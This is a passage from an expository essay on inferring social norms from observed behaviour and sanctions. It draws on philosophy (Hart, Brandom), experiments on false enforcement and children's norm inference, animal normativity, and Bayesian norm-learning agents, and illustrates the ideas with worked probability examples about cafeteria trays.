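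Bicchieri's definition makes norms harder to see, because it depends on what people would prefer if their expectations changed. *The Rules We Live By* also allows for social norms that "may not be enforced at all". *NormGym*'s definition excludes these, and part of what makes something a norm under it always happens in public. Hadfield and Weingast's own version is less restrictive, because it also counts people punishing themselves for doing wrong as enforcement, and nobody else can see that. Both versions still depend on beliefs. An observer can record who scolds whom, but she has to infer that the diners expect one another to agree with the scolding.

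Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, define sanctions as utterances or actions that convey social approval or disapproval. In their theory, people act by completing patterns from memory and context, much as a language model continues a text, rather than by maximising a reward. Formally, a sanction is socially caused information that reverses which of two acts a person is more likely to choose. Suppose a diner has a 60 per cent chance of leaving her tray, and hearing a stranger scolded for doing so cuts that to 30 per cent. The scolding is a sanction for her, even though nobody spoke to her. Leibo and colleagues consider this effect on third parties especially important. Someone who tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately doesn't punish the prime minister, but may change the friend's idea of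 how prime ministers ought to behave.

They call behaviour *normative* when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. The pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of precedent, and it has to hold among people who are mostly strangers. So one diner's outburst is not enough, nor is a rule that only one family enforces. The formal definition of a sanction is hard to apply to a passive record, because the observer would have to know what the diner would have done without hearing the scolding. On its own, the definition also covers information that conveys no disapproval, such as a friend's warning that the tray rack has just collapsed.

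### When nobody breaks the rule

A norm that works perfectly produces no sanctions. If every diner returns her tray to avoid a scolding, nobody gets scolded, and the canteen looks the same as one where everybody dislikes mess. Similarly, if the threat of a boycott always deters the seller, the buyers never carry it out.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) describes a group in which each encounter involves a potential rule-breaker, a victim and a bystander. Bystanders who are willing to punish signal this in advance, at a small loss to themselves. The potential rule-breaker obeys if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise, so no bystander ever has to punish anyone. An observer could see only the advance signals. In a canteen, the signal might be a regular looking up whenever somebody rises from a table, and the observer would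 have to guess what the look meant.

When compliance is high but imperfect, an observer may have to wait a long time to see enough violations. Suppose that if there were a norm of returning trays, people would reproach at least one in ten of those who left one. If she sees 29 abandoned trays and no reproach, she can reject the hypothesis that this norm exists at the usual 5 per cent level, since 0.9^29 is about 0.047. If a thousand people eat in the cafeteria each day and 90 per cent return their trays, she will see 29 abandoned trays before lunch is half over, but if 99.9 per cent return them, she will need about a month. These figures assume that she notices every reproach and that one reproach doesn't affect the chance of another.

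Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take a real case from an ethnography of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows but used only nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. They use only dark feathers and smoke every part of the arrow, including the feathers, over a grill. Some of this work seems useless, which suggests that rules are involved, but the men might also do it for pleasure or out of pride. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find better evidence in how others treat one man, whose arrows have brightly coloured feathers and are 2.3 metres long instead of the usual 1.4 to 1.7. Others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village.

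Without this man, the ethnographers would have had no enforcement to report. But with only one offender, the cause of the mockery is uncertain. The villagers may mock him because his arrows break a rule, or they may have already disliked him and found his arrows an easy target. The ethnographers called the arrows "another sign of his loss of 'Awá-ness'", which suggests that the villagers objected to more than the arrows.

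Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such rules *silly*, meaning that following them brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, however much they matter to the group. In their simulations of groups of 100, silly rules gave members more chances to learn how many others were willing to punish. When enforcement was a small burden, groups with many silly rules were better at surviving if members wrongly suspected a shortage of punishers, and broke up sooner if the shortage was real. When enforcement was a larger burden, having many silly rules made groups collapse quickly.

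An outside observer may benefit from silly rules too, since a community with many of them gives her more chances to see people react to a violation. A reproach over a silly rule also has fewer possible explanations, because people who object to a harmless act are not protecting themselves from a loss. But she is worse off than the simulated members, who know all the rules from the start.

### Reproaches without a norm

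An abandoned tray, by contrast, does harm others. A woman waiting for the table may protest because she wants to sit down. A man who can't stand dirty plates may complain about them in any canteen. A supervisor may scold junior staff for leaving their trays while leaving his own, and they may put up with it because he decides their pay. All three reproaches discourage people from leaving trays, but none requires a shared evaluation. Likewise, in Hadfield and Weingast's model, a buyer who boycotted alone might be acting only on her private idea of cheating.

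Observers can also miss sanctions altogether. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often sanction one another through silence, avoidance or exclusion, without saying which rule someone broke. Online communities often remove or ignore a post instead of explaining what was wrong with it. In the canteen, a lunch group may stop inviting a colleague who never clears up, and an observer would have to notice that the invitations had stopped.

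Bystanders' objections can be better evidence of a norm than those of the person who starts a quarrel. A diner across the room who objects to an abandoned tray probably doesn't want the table, but she may hate mess or be a friend of the cleaner. Her objection is stronger evidence of a norm if she ignores other mess, such as old newspapers.

Bystanders' support for the person who objects is further evidence of a norm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest reading their model as one in which victims always punish, but to no effect unless bystanders punish too. If other diners join in the criticism or turn away from the offender, they may share the objector's judgment. They may also be siding with a powerful person, so the evidence is stronger when the objector has less power than the offender. If a cleaner tells off a senior manager and the manager's colleagues back the cleaner, they are unlikely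 to be doing so out of fear of the cleaner.

Several incidents are better evidence than one. Leibo and colleagues hold that a norm exists only if enough people classify behaviour in mutually coherent ways. If ten unconnected diners object to abandoned trays on ten different days, and all of them excuse people on crutches, the pattern is hard to attribute to individual temperament. A widely shared dislike of mess could explain the objections, but it would less easily explain the shared exception.

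People sometimes also punish a person for punishing wrongly. Singapore exempts frail elderly people from its tray rule. Suppose a diner shouts at a frail old man for leaving his tray, and others rebuke her. They may recognise both the tray rule and the exemption, or they may think that nobody should shout at old people. The observer can compare this with their reaction when the same diner shouts just as loudly at a healthy young man. If they say nothing or support her, they are apparently judging whether each reproach was deserved.

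A group may also have what Axelrod called a *metanorm*, a norm that requires people to enforce another norm. One example is an honour system that obliges members to report violations. Under a metanorm, a reproach is good evidence that the group has a rule but weaker evidence that the person making it approves of the rule, since she may fear the consequences of staying silent.

### Enforcing a view one does not hold

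People may also enforce a norm without being obliged to, in order to look sincere. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, call publicly enforcing a norm that one doesn't privately endorse *false enforcement*. They argue that a person who has given in to social pressure may criticise a dissenter to make her own compliance look genuine.

They tested this in a wine tasting with 52 students, though a computer crash lost one student's data. Each student sat at a computer and believed she was tasting with five others, all simulated by the experimenters. Wines A and B came from the same bottle, while wine C contained vinegar. Before entering her own ratings, the student saw those of four tasters who praised A and rated B very poorly, on average below the vinegary wine. After her turn, the fifth simulated taster rated A and B equally. The student then rated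 the others' tasting ability, either publicly or anonymously.

Of the 51 students, 27 conformed by rating B below A. These conformists graded the four majority tasters higher than the dissenter in public, but lower in private. Students who had not conformed graded the dissenter higher in both conditions. An observer who saw only the public grades would have concluded that the conformists thought the dissenter a poor judge of wine.

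Some of the 27 may have sincerely preferred A. Eleven other students rated B above A, although the wines were identical and the majority had praised A, so ratings evidently varied by chance. But students who sincerely agreed with the majority should also have favoured the majority tasters in private.

Another experiment replaced the wine with a deliberately meaningless text by the physicist Alan Sokal, attributed to an invented Harvard philosopher. Sixteen students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Sixty others rated it publicly after four simulated readers had praised it, and gave it an average of 2.73, about a B minus. Those who had joined in the praise then graded others who had praised it above a lone critic when the grades were public, but gave both about the same grades in private.

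Willer and colleagues also tested whether enforcement makes people look sincere. They told 45 students about a person who had praised the Sokal text in a group discussion. Half of the students learned that this person had then rated another admirer's competence at 8 out of 10 and a critic's at 3. The rest learned that the person had given both a 5. The students then guessed the person's private opinion of the text on a ten-point scale. Those who had heard about the harsh rating guessed 7.73, compared with 6.31 for the others, and were less inclined to suspect the person of pretending.

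Kim and Zuckerman Sivan reply in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* (2017) that, according to various empirical accounts, people are often quite alert to the possibility that an enforcer is hiding her own deviance. The experiments by Willer and colleagues also differ from ordinary life. The students were strangers with little prospect of meeting again, they lost nothing by giving a bad grade, and the "norm" was an opinion about quality rather than a rule of conduct. Willer and colleagues expect that people would falsely enforce norms less often if doing so required a sacrifice. False enforcement may also require uncertainty about quality, since in a pilot with 18 students, the students rejected the majority's praise for the vinegary wine.

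False enforcement, like the case of the veiled women who misjudged one another's views, is evidence against private support for a norm but not against the norm's existence in Bicchieri's sense. Hadfield and Weingast's definition can also apply, since people enforce the evaluation and expect one another to share it. Only the attitude-based account of Brennan and his co-authors might imply that there is no norm.

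False enforcement may help a norm survive, because each insincere reproach makes support look more widespread. In simulations that Willer and Macy published with Damon Centola in 2005, a very small share of true believers could start a cascade in which most people complied with a norm and enforced it without believing in it. When the model let people gradually come to believe in the norm they were enforcing, the norm unexpectedly collapsed.

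An observer with a detailed record could look for people who object only when they have an audience. If a man criticises someone in front of others for abandoning a tray, but says nothing when the same person does it again and the two are alone, he may not believe in the rule. Or he may believe in it but be afraid to confront someone without allies.

### Hart and the outside observer

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that an observer could record both regular behaviour and hostile reactions and still miss what makes something a rule. Someone who watches a road junction learns that cars usually stop at a red light, and that people often react with hostility to drivers who don't. She can then predict traffic well, but for her the light is only a sign that cars will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain. Drivers who accept the rule treat the light as a reason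 to stop and as a justification for criticising those who don't. Hart called their perspective the *internal point of view*.

Hart's argument holds for an observer who records only regularities and hostility. Such an observer may record the same behavior from a driver who stops only to avoid a fine and a driver who accepts the rule. Hart knew that communities contain both kinds of people, and Bicchieri's two versions of the normative expectation also allow for both.

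The argument is weaker against an observer who also records what people say, because people who accept a rule tend to express that acceptance. According to Hart, they criticise breaches in terms such as "ought" and "wrong", and they acknowledge that such criticism is justified. The offender's response therefore matters as much as the reproach. A diner who says "Sorry, you're right" and goes back for his tray is treating the rule as a reason, whereas one who goes back glaring because the man who shouted is much bigger is complying out of fear.

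Words can also mislead, as false enforcement shows, and a diner may apologise just to end an unpleasant scene. An observer who hears many such exchanges therefore has good evidence that people in the canteen treat the rule as a reason in public, but weaker evidence that any one of them accepts it. Hart thought that an outsider could understand a group's rules without sharing them. She can report that the members accept a rule without accepting it herself, but she must infer their acceptance from what they do and say.

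### Brandom and mistaken sanctions

Robert Brandom raised a more radical objection in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Drawing on Wittgenstein, he argued that regular behaviour cannot determine which rule people are following. A thousand returned trays fit the rule "return your tray", but they also fit "return your tray unless the plate is green" if nobody has yet had a green plate. Whatever the next diner does, some rule that fits all the earlier behaviour will permit it, so the pattern alone doesn't determine what would count as a mistake.

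Brandom rejected the proposal that an act is wrong if the community punishes it. He argued that the punishments so far fit many different rules, and that people can punish by mistake, which would be impossible if punishment made an act wrong. In one of his examples, members of a community may enter a hut only if they show a leaf from a particular tree. If the others beat an intruder with sticks, an observer can describe the penalty without mentioning norms. But if they instead forbid the intruder to attend a festival, the observer can recognise this as a penalty only by understanding that people need permission to attend, which is another norm. Brandom concluded that norms cannot be fully explained by behaviour described without mentioning norms.

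This is a serious objection to defining norms as patterns of punishment, but it matters less to an observer who just wants to know which rule a canteen probably has. She needs to compare only the plausible rules, and few communities would make an exception for green plates. That judgement, like the assumptions Manski describes, comes from outside the record. Sanctions can then help her choose between the plausible rules. If diners scold a man who leaves an empty tray, for instance, the rule probably covers more than dirty plates. She still won't know how the rule applies to cases that have never arisen.

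Mistaken sanctions are a more practical difficulty, because the observer may take them as evidence of what the rule is. To identify a mistaken reproach, she can watch whether other people correct the person who made it. Their corrections may also be mistaken, as Brandom's argument implies, so she could look for people who correct the correctors, but such evidence soon becomes scarce in a canteen. Still, if most of the corrections she sees agree, a single rule with a few errors explains them better than a separate rule for every incident.

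### Norms in animals

Researchers cannot ask animals what they think one ought to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity*, the literature on social norms and related capacities in animals has nevertheless grown significantly in recent decades, partly because animals' social lives turned out to be more complex than philosophers had assumed.

*In search of animal normativity* (Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) argues that disputes about psychology have held this research back. Some theorists hold that norms depend on an ability to share intentions, others on a mental system specialised for rules, and others on general kinds of learning. Bicchieri's account seems to require the ability to think about what others think ought to be done. Because researchers disagree about what an animal would need in order to have norms, they also disagree about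 what would count as evidence that it has them.

Research on animal culture had a similar problem in the 1990s. Sceptics held that culture required teaching or imitation, so they did not count the spread of potato washing among Japanese macaques as culture. The field progressed when researchers began by identifying behaviour that animals learn from one another, then investigated the mental processes behind it. Westra and colleagues propose the same order for studying norms. They define a *normative regularity* as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community".

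The pattern must be robust enough to support predictions, but not every animal has to do the same thing. Different ranks or sexes may have different roles, and some patterns consist of avoiding an act. A pattern is *socially maintained* if individuals keep to it because of how others react to conformity and non-conformity. This excludes animals gathering at the only water source in a dry landscape, since each would go there even without the others. It also excludes patterns that arise merely from copying. The reactions may be penalties, such as aggression or avoidance, or rewards, such as inclusion in group activities or higher status. Westra and colleagues add that evidence of rewards may need support from evidence of penalties to firmly establish that others' reactions maintain the pattern.

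Reactions can encourage conformity even when no one means to punish, as when an animal's odd behaviour confuses the others and they keep away from it. Retaliation by the victim can also be enough, without uninvolved third parties taking part. Many theorists treat punishment by third parties as a mark of norms, and some sceptics argue that chimpanzees lack norms because such punishment seems rare among them. Westra and colleagues cite reports of it in chimpanzees, vervet monkeys and cleaner fish, which feed on the skin of larger "client" fish. When a female cleaner cheats by eating a client's mucus, her male partner chases her aggressively. But the male also has a personal stake, because he may lose his meal if an angry client swims away.

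To show that reactions maintain a pattern, a researcher has to show that individuals would conform less without them, and seeing punishment does not establish this. If a canteen's most frequent scolder retires and the return rate stays at 90 per cent, her scolding may never have mattered, other diners may have taken over from her, or people may not have noticed that she has gone.

Normative regularities are also a broader category than social norms in Bicchieri's sense. A normative regularity can be a pattern that subordinates follow only because a dominant animal attacks them when they don't. Westra and colleagues want their concept to cover dominance hierarchies as well as familiar human norms about greetings, food and theft. They expect later research to distinguish simpler kinds of norm from more complex ones.

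Some critics object that this leaves out what makes norms distinctive. The psychologists Marco Schmidt and Hannes Rakoczy, for example, connect norms with a capacity to understand what "we" as a group demand of one another, which they take to be uniquely human. Other critics say that advocates of animal norms cannot set psychological capacities aside and have paid too little attention to testing their hypotheses. Andrews (2020) takes a middle position in *Naïve Normativity*. She keeps key features of Bicchieri's account but lowers its mental requirements to four: recognising agents, distinguishing one's own group from others, learning the group's traditions from its members, and responding to what is appropriate. The last is the hardest to observe, because an ape that avoids an act may think it inappropriate or may only have learned that it leads to a beating.

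## How people and Bayesian models infer norms from conduct

People are much quicker to see a norm in other people's conduct than biologists are to see one in apes, even after years of watching. Children sometimes infer a rule from a single pointless action, and adults revise their opinion about a norm when a stranger leaves a tray behind or a bystander objects. Psychologists and computer scientists have written this inference as an explicit calculation, which makes it clearer how strongly the conclusion depends on the explanations the observer considers.

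### A rule from a single action

Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, tested how little evidence a three-year-old needs to infer a norm. An adult rummaged in her bag, pulled out an object and something to use as a tool, laughed in surprise, and did something pointless with them as if she had just thought of it. In one task, she used a horizontal piece of wood to push a coloured object forward. She never named the action or said it was the right way to do it. A puppet that had supposedly been asleep then got the same result by a slightly different method, and the researchers recorded whether the child objected.

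Each of the 48 children saw one of three versions. In the first, the adult made eye contact with the child and demonstrated the action. In the second, a stranger working at the next table did the same on purpose, without looking at the child. In the third, the stranger did it by accident and said "Oops!" A second experiment, with 48 other children, used junk from a trash bag so the objects would not seem to have a proper use. Each child had four chances to object, and the table shows the average number of objections.

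| | Adult showed the child | Stranger did it on purpose | Stranger did it by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from the adult's own bag | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Junk from a trash bag | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

In both experiments, children objected significantly more often after an intentional action than after an accident. Whether the adult had addressed the child made no significant difference. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds are "promiscuous normativists", who infer norms that exist neither in the actor's mind nor in the culture.

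However, children did not object to most of the puppet's actions. They objected about 40 per cent of the time in the version with the highest rate, and only 20 per cent after watching the stranger handle junk. Schmidt and colleagues call the rates rather low and suggest that some children were too shy to speak up.

They counted "You should not do it this way!" as an objection, which clearly appeals to a rule, but they also counted "Like this!" and telling the adult that the puppet was doing it differently. A child who says "Like this!" may think that the puppet is trying to copy the adult and has failed. That would also explain why accidents drew few objections, since nobody would expect the puppet to copy an accident. All three groups had also practised correcting the puppet's mistakes in a warm-up game, so the practice cannot explain the differences between them, but it may have made objections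 more common overall.

Some of the expectations behind norms may develop much earlier. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured 11-month-olds' pupils, which widen in surprise. The infants showed surprise when someone who behaved like the others met with disapproval and exclusion, and when someone who behaved differently met with approval. They apparently expected conformity to bring approval, but they may only have expected individuals who act alike to get along, which requires no idea of what anyone ought to do.

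### From what a group does to what its members should do

Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2016), in *So it is, so it shall be*, studied what people infer from the habits of a whole group. They told children aged 4 to 13, and adults, about two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, which differed in harmless ways, such as what they ate and the music they listened to. Nobody told the participants what group members were supposed to do. Participants then judged individuals, including some who behaved like the other group, like a Hibble who played with the Glerks' toys.

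According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, the children thought it was bad for a Hibble to behave like a Glerk. This tendency declined with age, and adults did not share the judgement. Children were also less negative when the researchers introduced the characters as individuals ("This one listens to this kind of music") instead of as a group ("Hibbles listen to this kind of music").

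The difference in wording matters here because someone who only watches a canteen sees individual diners and hears no general statement about them. A general statement about Hibbles may already sound like a rule to a child, so children would probably infer a rule less readily from behaviour they had only watched than they did in the experiment.

*Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that adults also confuse what is common with what is right. It cites a survey in 30 European countries about questionable behaviour, such as casual sex and paying cash to avoid taxes. The more common people thought a behaviour was, the more justifiable they tended to find it. But they may not have inferred the rule from the frequency. Someone who sees nothing wrong with paying cash may do it herself, have friends who do, and so think it is common. The survey asked about familiar behaviour, whereas the adults in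 the experiment by Roberts and colleagues judged the harmless habits of invented groups. Adults might therefore confuse what is common with what is right in some settings but not in others.

Even young children distinguish norms from preferences when someone tells them which is which. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, invited 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. The children chose the items they liked, then heard an adult or another child recommend different ones, either as the conventional choice or as a personal favourite. They gave up their own choice more often for a convention, even when the other speaker was a child, so deference to adults cannot fully explain the result. But the children relied on what the speaker said. If someone had silently put out blue cups, they would have had to guess whether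 blue was the rule or a favourite colour.

Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, report that after only brief exposure to a new social environment, children inferred its norms about treating others well and adjusted their own behaviour to match. However, people can adjust to what others do without knowing why they do it.

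In 2016, Stefanie Keupp and colleagues reported that preschoolers copied causally irrelevant actions selectively, and copied them less when doing so meant a material loss. Zhao (2023) found that this restraint depends on what the actions look like. Ninety-three children aged four to six watched a demonstration of how to earn stickers by putting tokens into a tube, with extra steps that reduced their earnings. The children copied the extra steps faithfully when they looked like a ritual, and so earned fewer stickers, but otherwise skipped them and earned as many as possible.

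A child who gives up stickers to copy a ritual evidently values something about it besides the result. She may think people are supposed to do it this way, or she may enjoy the ritual or want to please the adult. For a passive observer, copying that requires a sacrifice is therefore better evidence that the child believes in a rule than copying that doesn't, but it does not establish that she does.

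### Tan and Ong's networks

Tan and Ong studied how adults separate norms from desires by describing an imaginary restaurant with two people, Bailey and Casey. Bailey has finished eating and can return the tray or leave it. Casey is watching without Bailey's knowledge. If Bailey leaves the tray, Casey can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. An onlooker sees what both do and has to infer what each wants and whether the restaurant has a norm.

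Tan and Ong represented the onlooker's possible theories as *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. The three main versions all have an arrow from each person's desire to their action, but differ in what the norm affects. In the fully connected version, a norm changes what people want and also affects their actions directly, so someone who still doesn't want to return a tray may do so anyway. In the joint-effect version, the norm affects actions but not desires. In the desire-mediation version, it affects actions only by changing desires. They also tested a network without norms and one without desires.

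Tan and Ong recruited 200 US adults online. Every participant considered the tray scenario and another in which Avery drops crumpled paper in the street and Darcy can object. For each scenario, Tan and Ong randomly assigned participants to one of five sets of questions. Four sets asked for the probabilities needed to calculate each network's predictions, such as how likely the norm was to exist and how likely Bailey was to return the tray given a particular desire and norm. The fifth, answered by 49 participants in the tray scenario and 51 in the littering scenario, asked what people would conclude after seeing someone act. The researchers compared these conclusions with the predictions calculated from the other participants' answers.

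The last two columns of the table give the correlation between predicted and actual judgements, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

| Network | Norm affects desires | Norm affects actions directly | Trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Yes | Yes | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | No | Yes | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | Yes | No | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | No norm included | No norm included | 0.944 | 0.772 |
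| Norm only | No desires included | Yes | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In both scenarios, people considered a norm less likely after someone broke it, and more likely again if the onlooker then objected. They also said a norm would make Bailey and Casey more likely to want the tray returned. They thought a norm made returning the tray and asking for its return more likely even with the person's desire held fixed. These answers support the fully connected network, since the other two main versions each leave out one of these effects.

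The correlations for littering also support the fully connected network. The desire-mediation network overestimated how strongly people would still believe in the norm after Avery littered, because it attributed the act mainly to a desire to litter. In the fully connected network, littering is evidence against the norm in two ways. Littering is unlikely where the norm exists, and it suggests that Avery wanted to litter, which is also less likely where the norm exists.

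For trays, however, the two rejected networks fitted better than the fully connected one, and the network without norms did equally well. Tan and Ong suggest that participants' assumptions varied widely, which made the networks harder to distinguish, and that norms stand out more when they forbid something people want to do. But the tray results alone give no reason to think that people need the idea of a norm to judge such a scene.

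Small differences between the correlations may mean little, because each correlation compares only a handful of average judgements. A correlation also does not reflect consistent errors, so a network that overestimated every probability by the same amount would still score 1. Many participants were nearly certain that the norms existed before seeing anyone act, so seeing people comply could not make them much surer. Tan and Ong recommend using more unusual settings in future experiments.

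The study tests whether people's conclusions follow from assumptions like their own. It doesn't test whether those conclusions are correct, because there was no fact about whether Bailey's restaurant had a norm. The networks also left out mere regularities, so participants could judge whether Bailey wanted to return the tray or whether there was a norm, but not whether people in the restaurant were copying one another.

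### Five strangers return their trays

In Tan and Ong's networks, each person has separate desires, and only a norm can influence several people at once. To take an invented example, suppose an observer in an unfamiliar cafeteria thinks there is a 0.2 chance that it has a norm of returning trays. If it does, each stranger returns a tray with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.4, because some people like clean tables and others don't care, and each person's preference is independent of everyone else's.

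She then watches five strangers return their trays. The probability of this is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, if there is a norm, and 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, if there is not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a norm is now

(0.2 × 0.9⁵) / (0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.4⁵) ≈ 0.94

She has become almost certain without hearing a single reproach. But she has overlooked the possibility that the strangers have similar tastes. The cafeteria might belong to a hospital, for instance, where nearly everyone has learned to dislike dirty plates. Suppose she gives this shared preference the same prior probability as the norm, 0.2, and the same rate of compliance, 0.9. That leaves 0.6 for neither. The probability of a norm is then

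(0.2 × 0.9⁵) / (0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.6 × 0.4⁵) ≈ 0.49

The strangers might also be copying one another. Suppose the first stranger returns a tray with probability 0.4, and each later one does what the previous person did with probability 0.9. The probability of five returns is then 0.4 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.26. If copying also has a prior of 0.2, the posterior probability of a norm falls further.

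| Explanations considered | Norm | Shared preference | Copying | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 0.94 | – | – | 0.06 |
| Norm and shared preference | 0.49 | 0.49 | – | 0.03 |
| Norm, shared preference and copying | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The strangers behaved the same way in every row. This is strong evidence that they have something in common, since five people with independent tastes would rarely all return their trays. The 0.94 in the first calculation was based on the assumption that a norm was the only thing they could have in common.

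The norm's probability would never pass 0.5 while the shared preference remained a possible explanation, however many more strangers returned their trays. A break in the pattern would do more to distinguish a norm from copying. If one stranger leaves a tray and the next returns hers, her return is nine times as likely under a norm as under copying, at least if copiers look only at the person just before them.

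A reproach could help separate a norm from a shared preference. Suppose that a sixth stranger leaves his tray and a bystander objects. If the bystander would object with probability 0.3 under a norm, 0.1 under a shared preference and 0.02 under neither, the norm's probability rises from 0.49 to 0.74. If people who dislike mess would object just as often as people who believe in a norm, the probability would stay at 0.49. The observer therefore needs to know roughly how readily people complain about things that merely annoy them.

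It is sometimes reasonable to assume that only norms are shared. If the observer has good reason to think a widespread taste for returning trays is very unlikely, she might give it a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.2. If the calculation leaves out copying, the norm's probability would then be 0.89. The assumption is safer for arbitrary practices, such as the Awá men's use of dark feathers on their arrows, than for practices with an obvious benefit to the person doing them, such as putting up an umbrella.

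### Agents that learn rules by watching

Computer scientists have built artificial agents that make similar inferences about many possible rules at once. Some early agents learned norms by noticing what other agents punished, but this works badly where nearly everyone complies. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore tried to identify norms from the states that agents avoided or always reached. In 2016, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues proposed a Bayesian method that learns from both compliance and violations. According to Cranefield's *A Bayesian approach to learning norms from observation in multi-agent systems*, the method has two sources of evidence, sanctions and reasoning about the observed agents' goals.

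Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (the Tan of Tan and Ong) developed this approach further in 2024. They started from a *Markov game*, in which several agents repeatedly act, change the state of a shared world, and receive rewards. Their *norm-augmented Markov game* adds rules that agents may believe in.

A norm in this framework is a test of an agent's history, meaning everything the agent has done and the states it has been in. The test gives 0 if the history complies with the norm and 1 if it violates it. Because the test covers the whole history, a norm can include a deadline. For example, one rule requires an agent with the role of cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps of finding it more than 30 per cent polluted. Other norms prohibit actions with a certain effect, such as moving onto another agent's territory where there are apples.

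Breaking a norm has a cost, which represents how strongly the agent is motivated to comply. An agent that is unsure whether a norm exists weights the cost by its degree of belief. Its reward becomes

r′ = r − Σ p(v) · C(v) · v(h)

where *r* is the ordinary reward, *p(v)* is the probability that norm *v* is in force, *C(v)* is the cost of breaking it, and *v(h)* is the result of the test on history *h*. For example, an agent that is 60 per cent sure of a rule with a cost of 5 loses 3 by breaking it. In these experiments, however, the learning agent that only watched others complied with a rule once it was confident enough.

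To learn a norm from other agents, the learner works out what they would do if they believed in it. It plans from their point of view and estimates the long-term value of each action. It then assumes that they choose higher-value actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the value.

In an invented example, an agent passes an apple on another agent's land. Without a norm, taking the apple is worth 2 and walking past is worth 0, so the agent walks past with probability 0.12. If a norm lowers the value of taking the apple by 4, to −2, the agent walks past with probability 0.88. Each time a learner sees someone walk past an apple, it multiplies its odds that the norm exists by about 7.4. A learner that starts with a probability of 0.05 reaches 0.28 after one observation, 0.74 after two and 0.96 after three.

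This calculation requires the learner to know what the other agents want. Agents who merely disliked the apples in that area would also walk past them, since a penalty for breaking a rule is equivalent to a lower reward. The learner also assumes that all the others share the same norms and act as if they know them with certainty, so it does not have to infer each agent's beliefs.

Even so, considering every combination of candidate norms would take far too long, because 68 candidates give 2⁶⁸ combinations, or about 300 billion billion. The learner therefore updates its belief in each norm separately, calculating how likely the observed actions would be if that norm were the only one in force.

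### True rules and false ones

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their method in a simulated world of apple trees, marked territories and a river. Agents gained rewards by eating apples, which grew back more slowly as the river became polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as cleaning the river and giving apples to the agent who cleaned it. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps while acting in the same world. The agents could not sanction one another, so the newcomer had to learn from conduct alone.

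It learned most of the norms in that time, whereas methods that learn by trial and error, without planning from a model of the world, had needed millions of steps. By the end, its recall was 0.83, meaning that on average it assigned a probability of at least 95 per cent to 83 per cent of the true norms. But it also learned many rules that nobody was following. Its precision was 0.32, so only about a third of the rules it learned were true norms.

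With five true norms, these averages imply that it inferred roughly 13 rules, about nine of them false. With only one norm in force, precision was 0.06 and recall 0.57, which again implies about nine false rules. With more observation, it found more of the true norms but also inferred more false ones. A quarter of the way through the test with five norms, precision was higher, at 0.47, but recall was only 0.25.

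One false rule the newcomer inferred was that agents must not move when the river is more than 55 per cent polluted. The experienced agents cleaned the river regularly, so it never became that dirty, and the newcomer never saw anyone move in those conditions. The newcomer mistook a situation that had not arisen for one that agents were avoiding.

A tiny bias can produce such a mistake if it acts at every step. Suppose the agents' ordinary behaviour, which keeps the river clean, seems 2 per cent more likely at each step under the false rule than without it. Over 300 steps, this would multiply the odds of the false rule by 1.02³⁰⁰, or about 380, and raise its probability from 0.05 to 0.95. To correct the mistake, the newcomer would have to see an agent move beside a filthy river, but the real cleaning norm prevents this.

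The framework also makes the rule about the filthy river hard to reject in principle. It defines the learner's prior belief in a norm as the probability that all agents' histories will comply with it nearly all the time. The river rule meets that standard because nobody ever broke it, and it is false only in the sense that no experienced agent believed in it. The definition therefore includes patterns that have nothing to do with what anyone thinks others ought to do.

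Other false rules overlapped with true ones. If agents always clean the river when it is more than 30 per cent polluted, they also clean it when it is more than 40 per cent polluted. A learner that considered the two rules together could recognise that the first makes the second unnecessary, which statisticians call *explaining away*. The newcomer updated its belief in each rule separately, so it could become confident of both. The cafeteria observer would make the same error if she compared the norm and the shared preference separately with independent tastes. Each would get a probability of 0.94, even though either one alone would explain what she saw.

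The newcomer also failed to learn a true norm that was hard to follow. The farmer was supposed to pay the cleaner in apples, but had to run after the cleaner to hand them over and often did not manage it in time. After 300 steps, the newcomer's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that a better learner would distinguish failed attempts from the absence of a norm. Similarly, if diners in a canteen carry their trays to a full rack, look for a space and then put the trays down on the nearest table, counting only the returned trays would miss good evidence that they were trying to comply.

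### When a mistaken belief creates the rule

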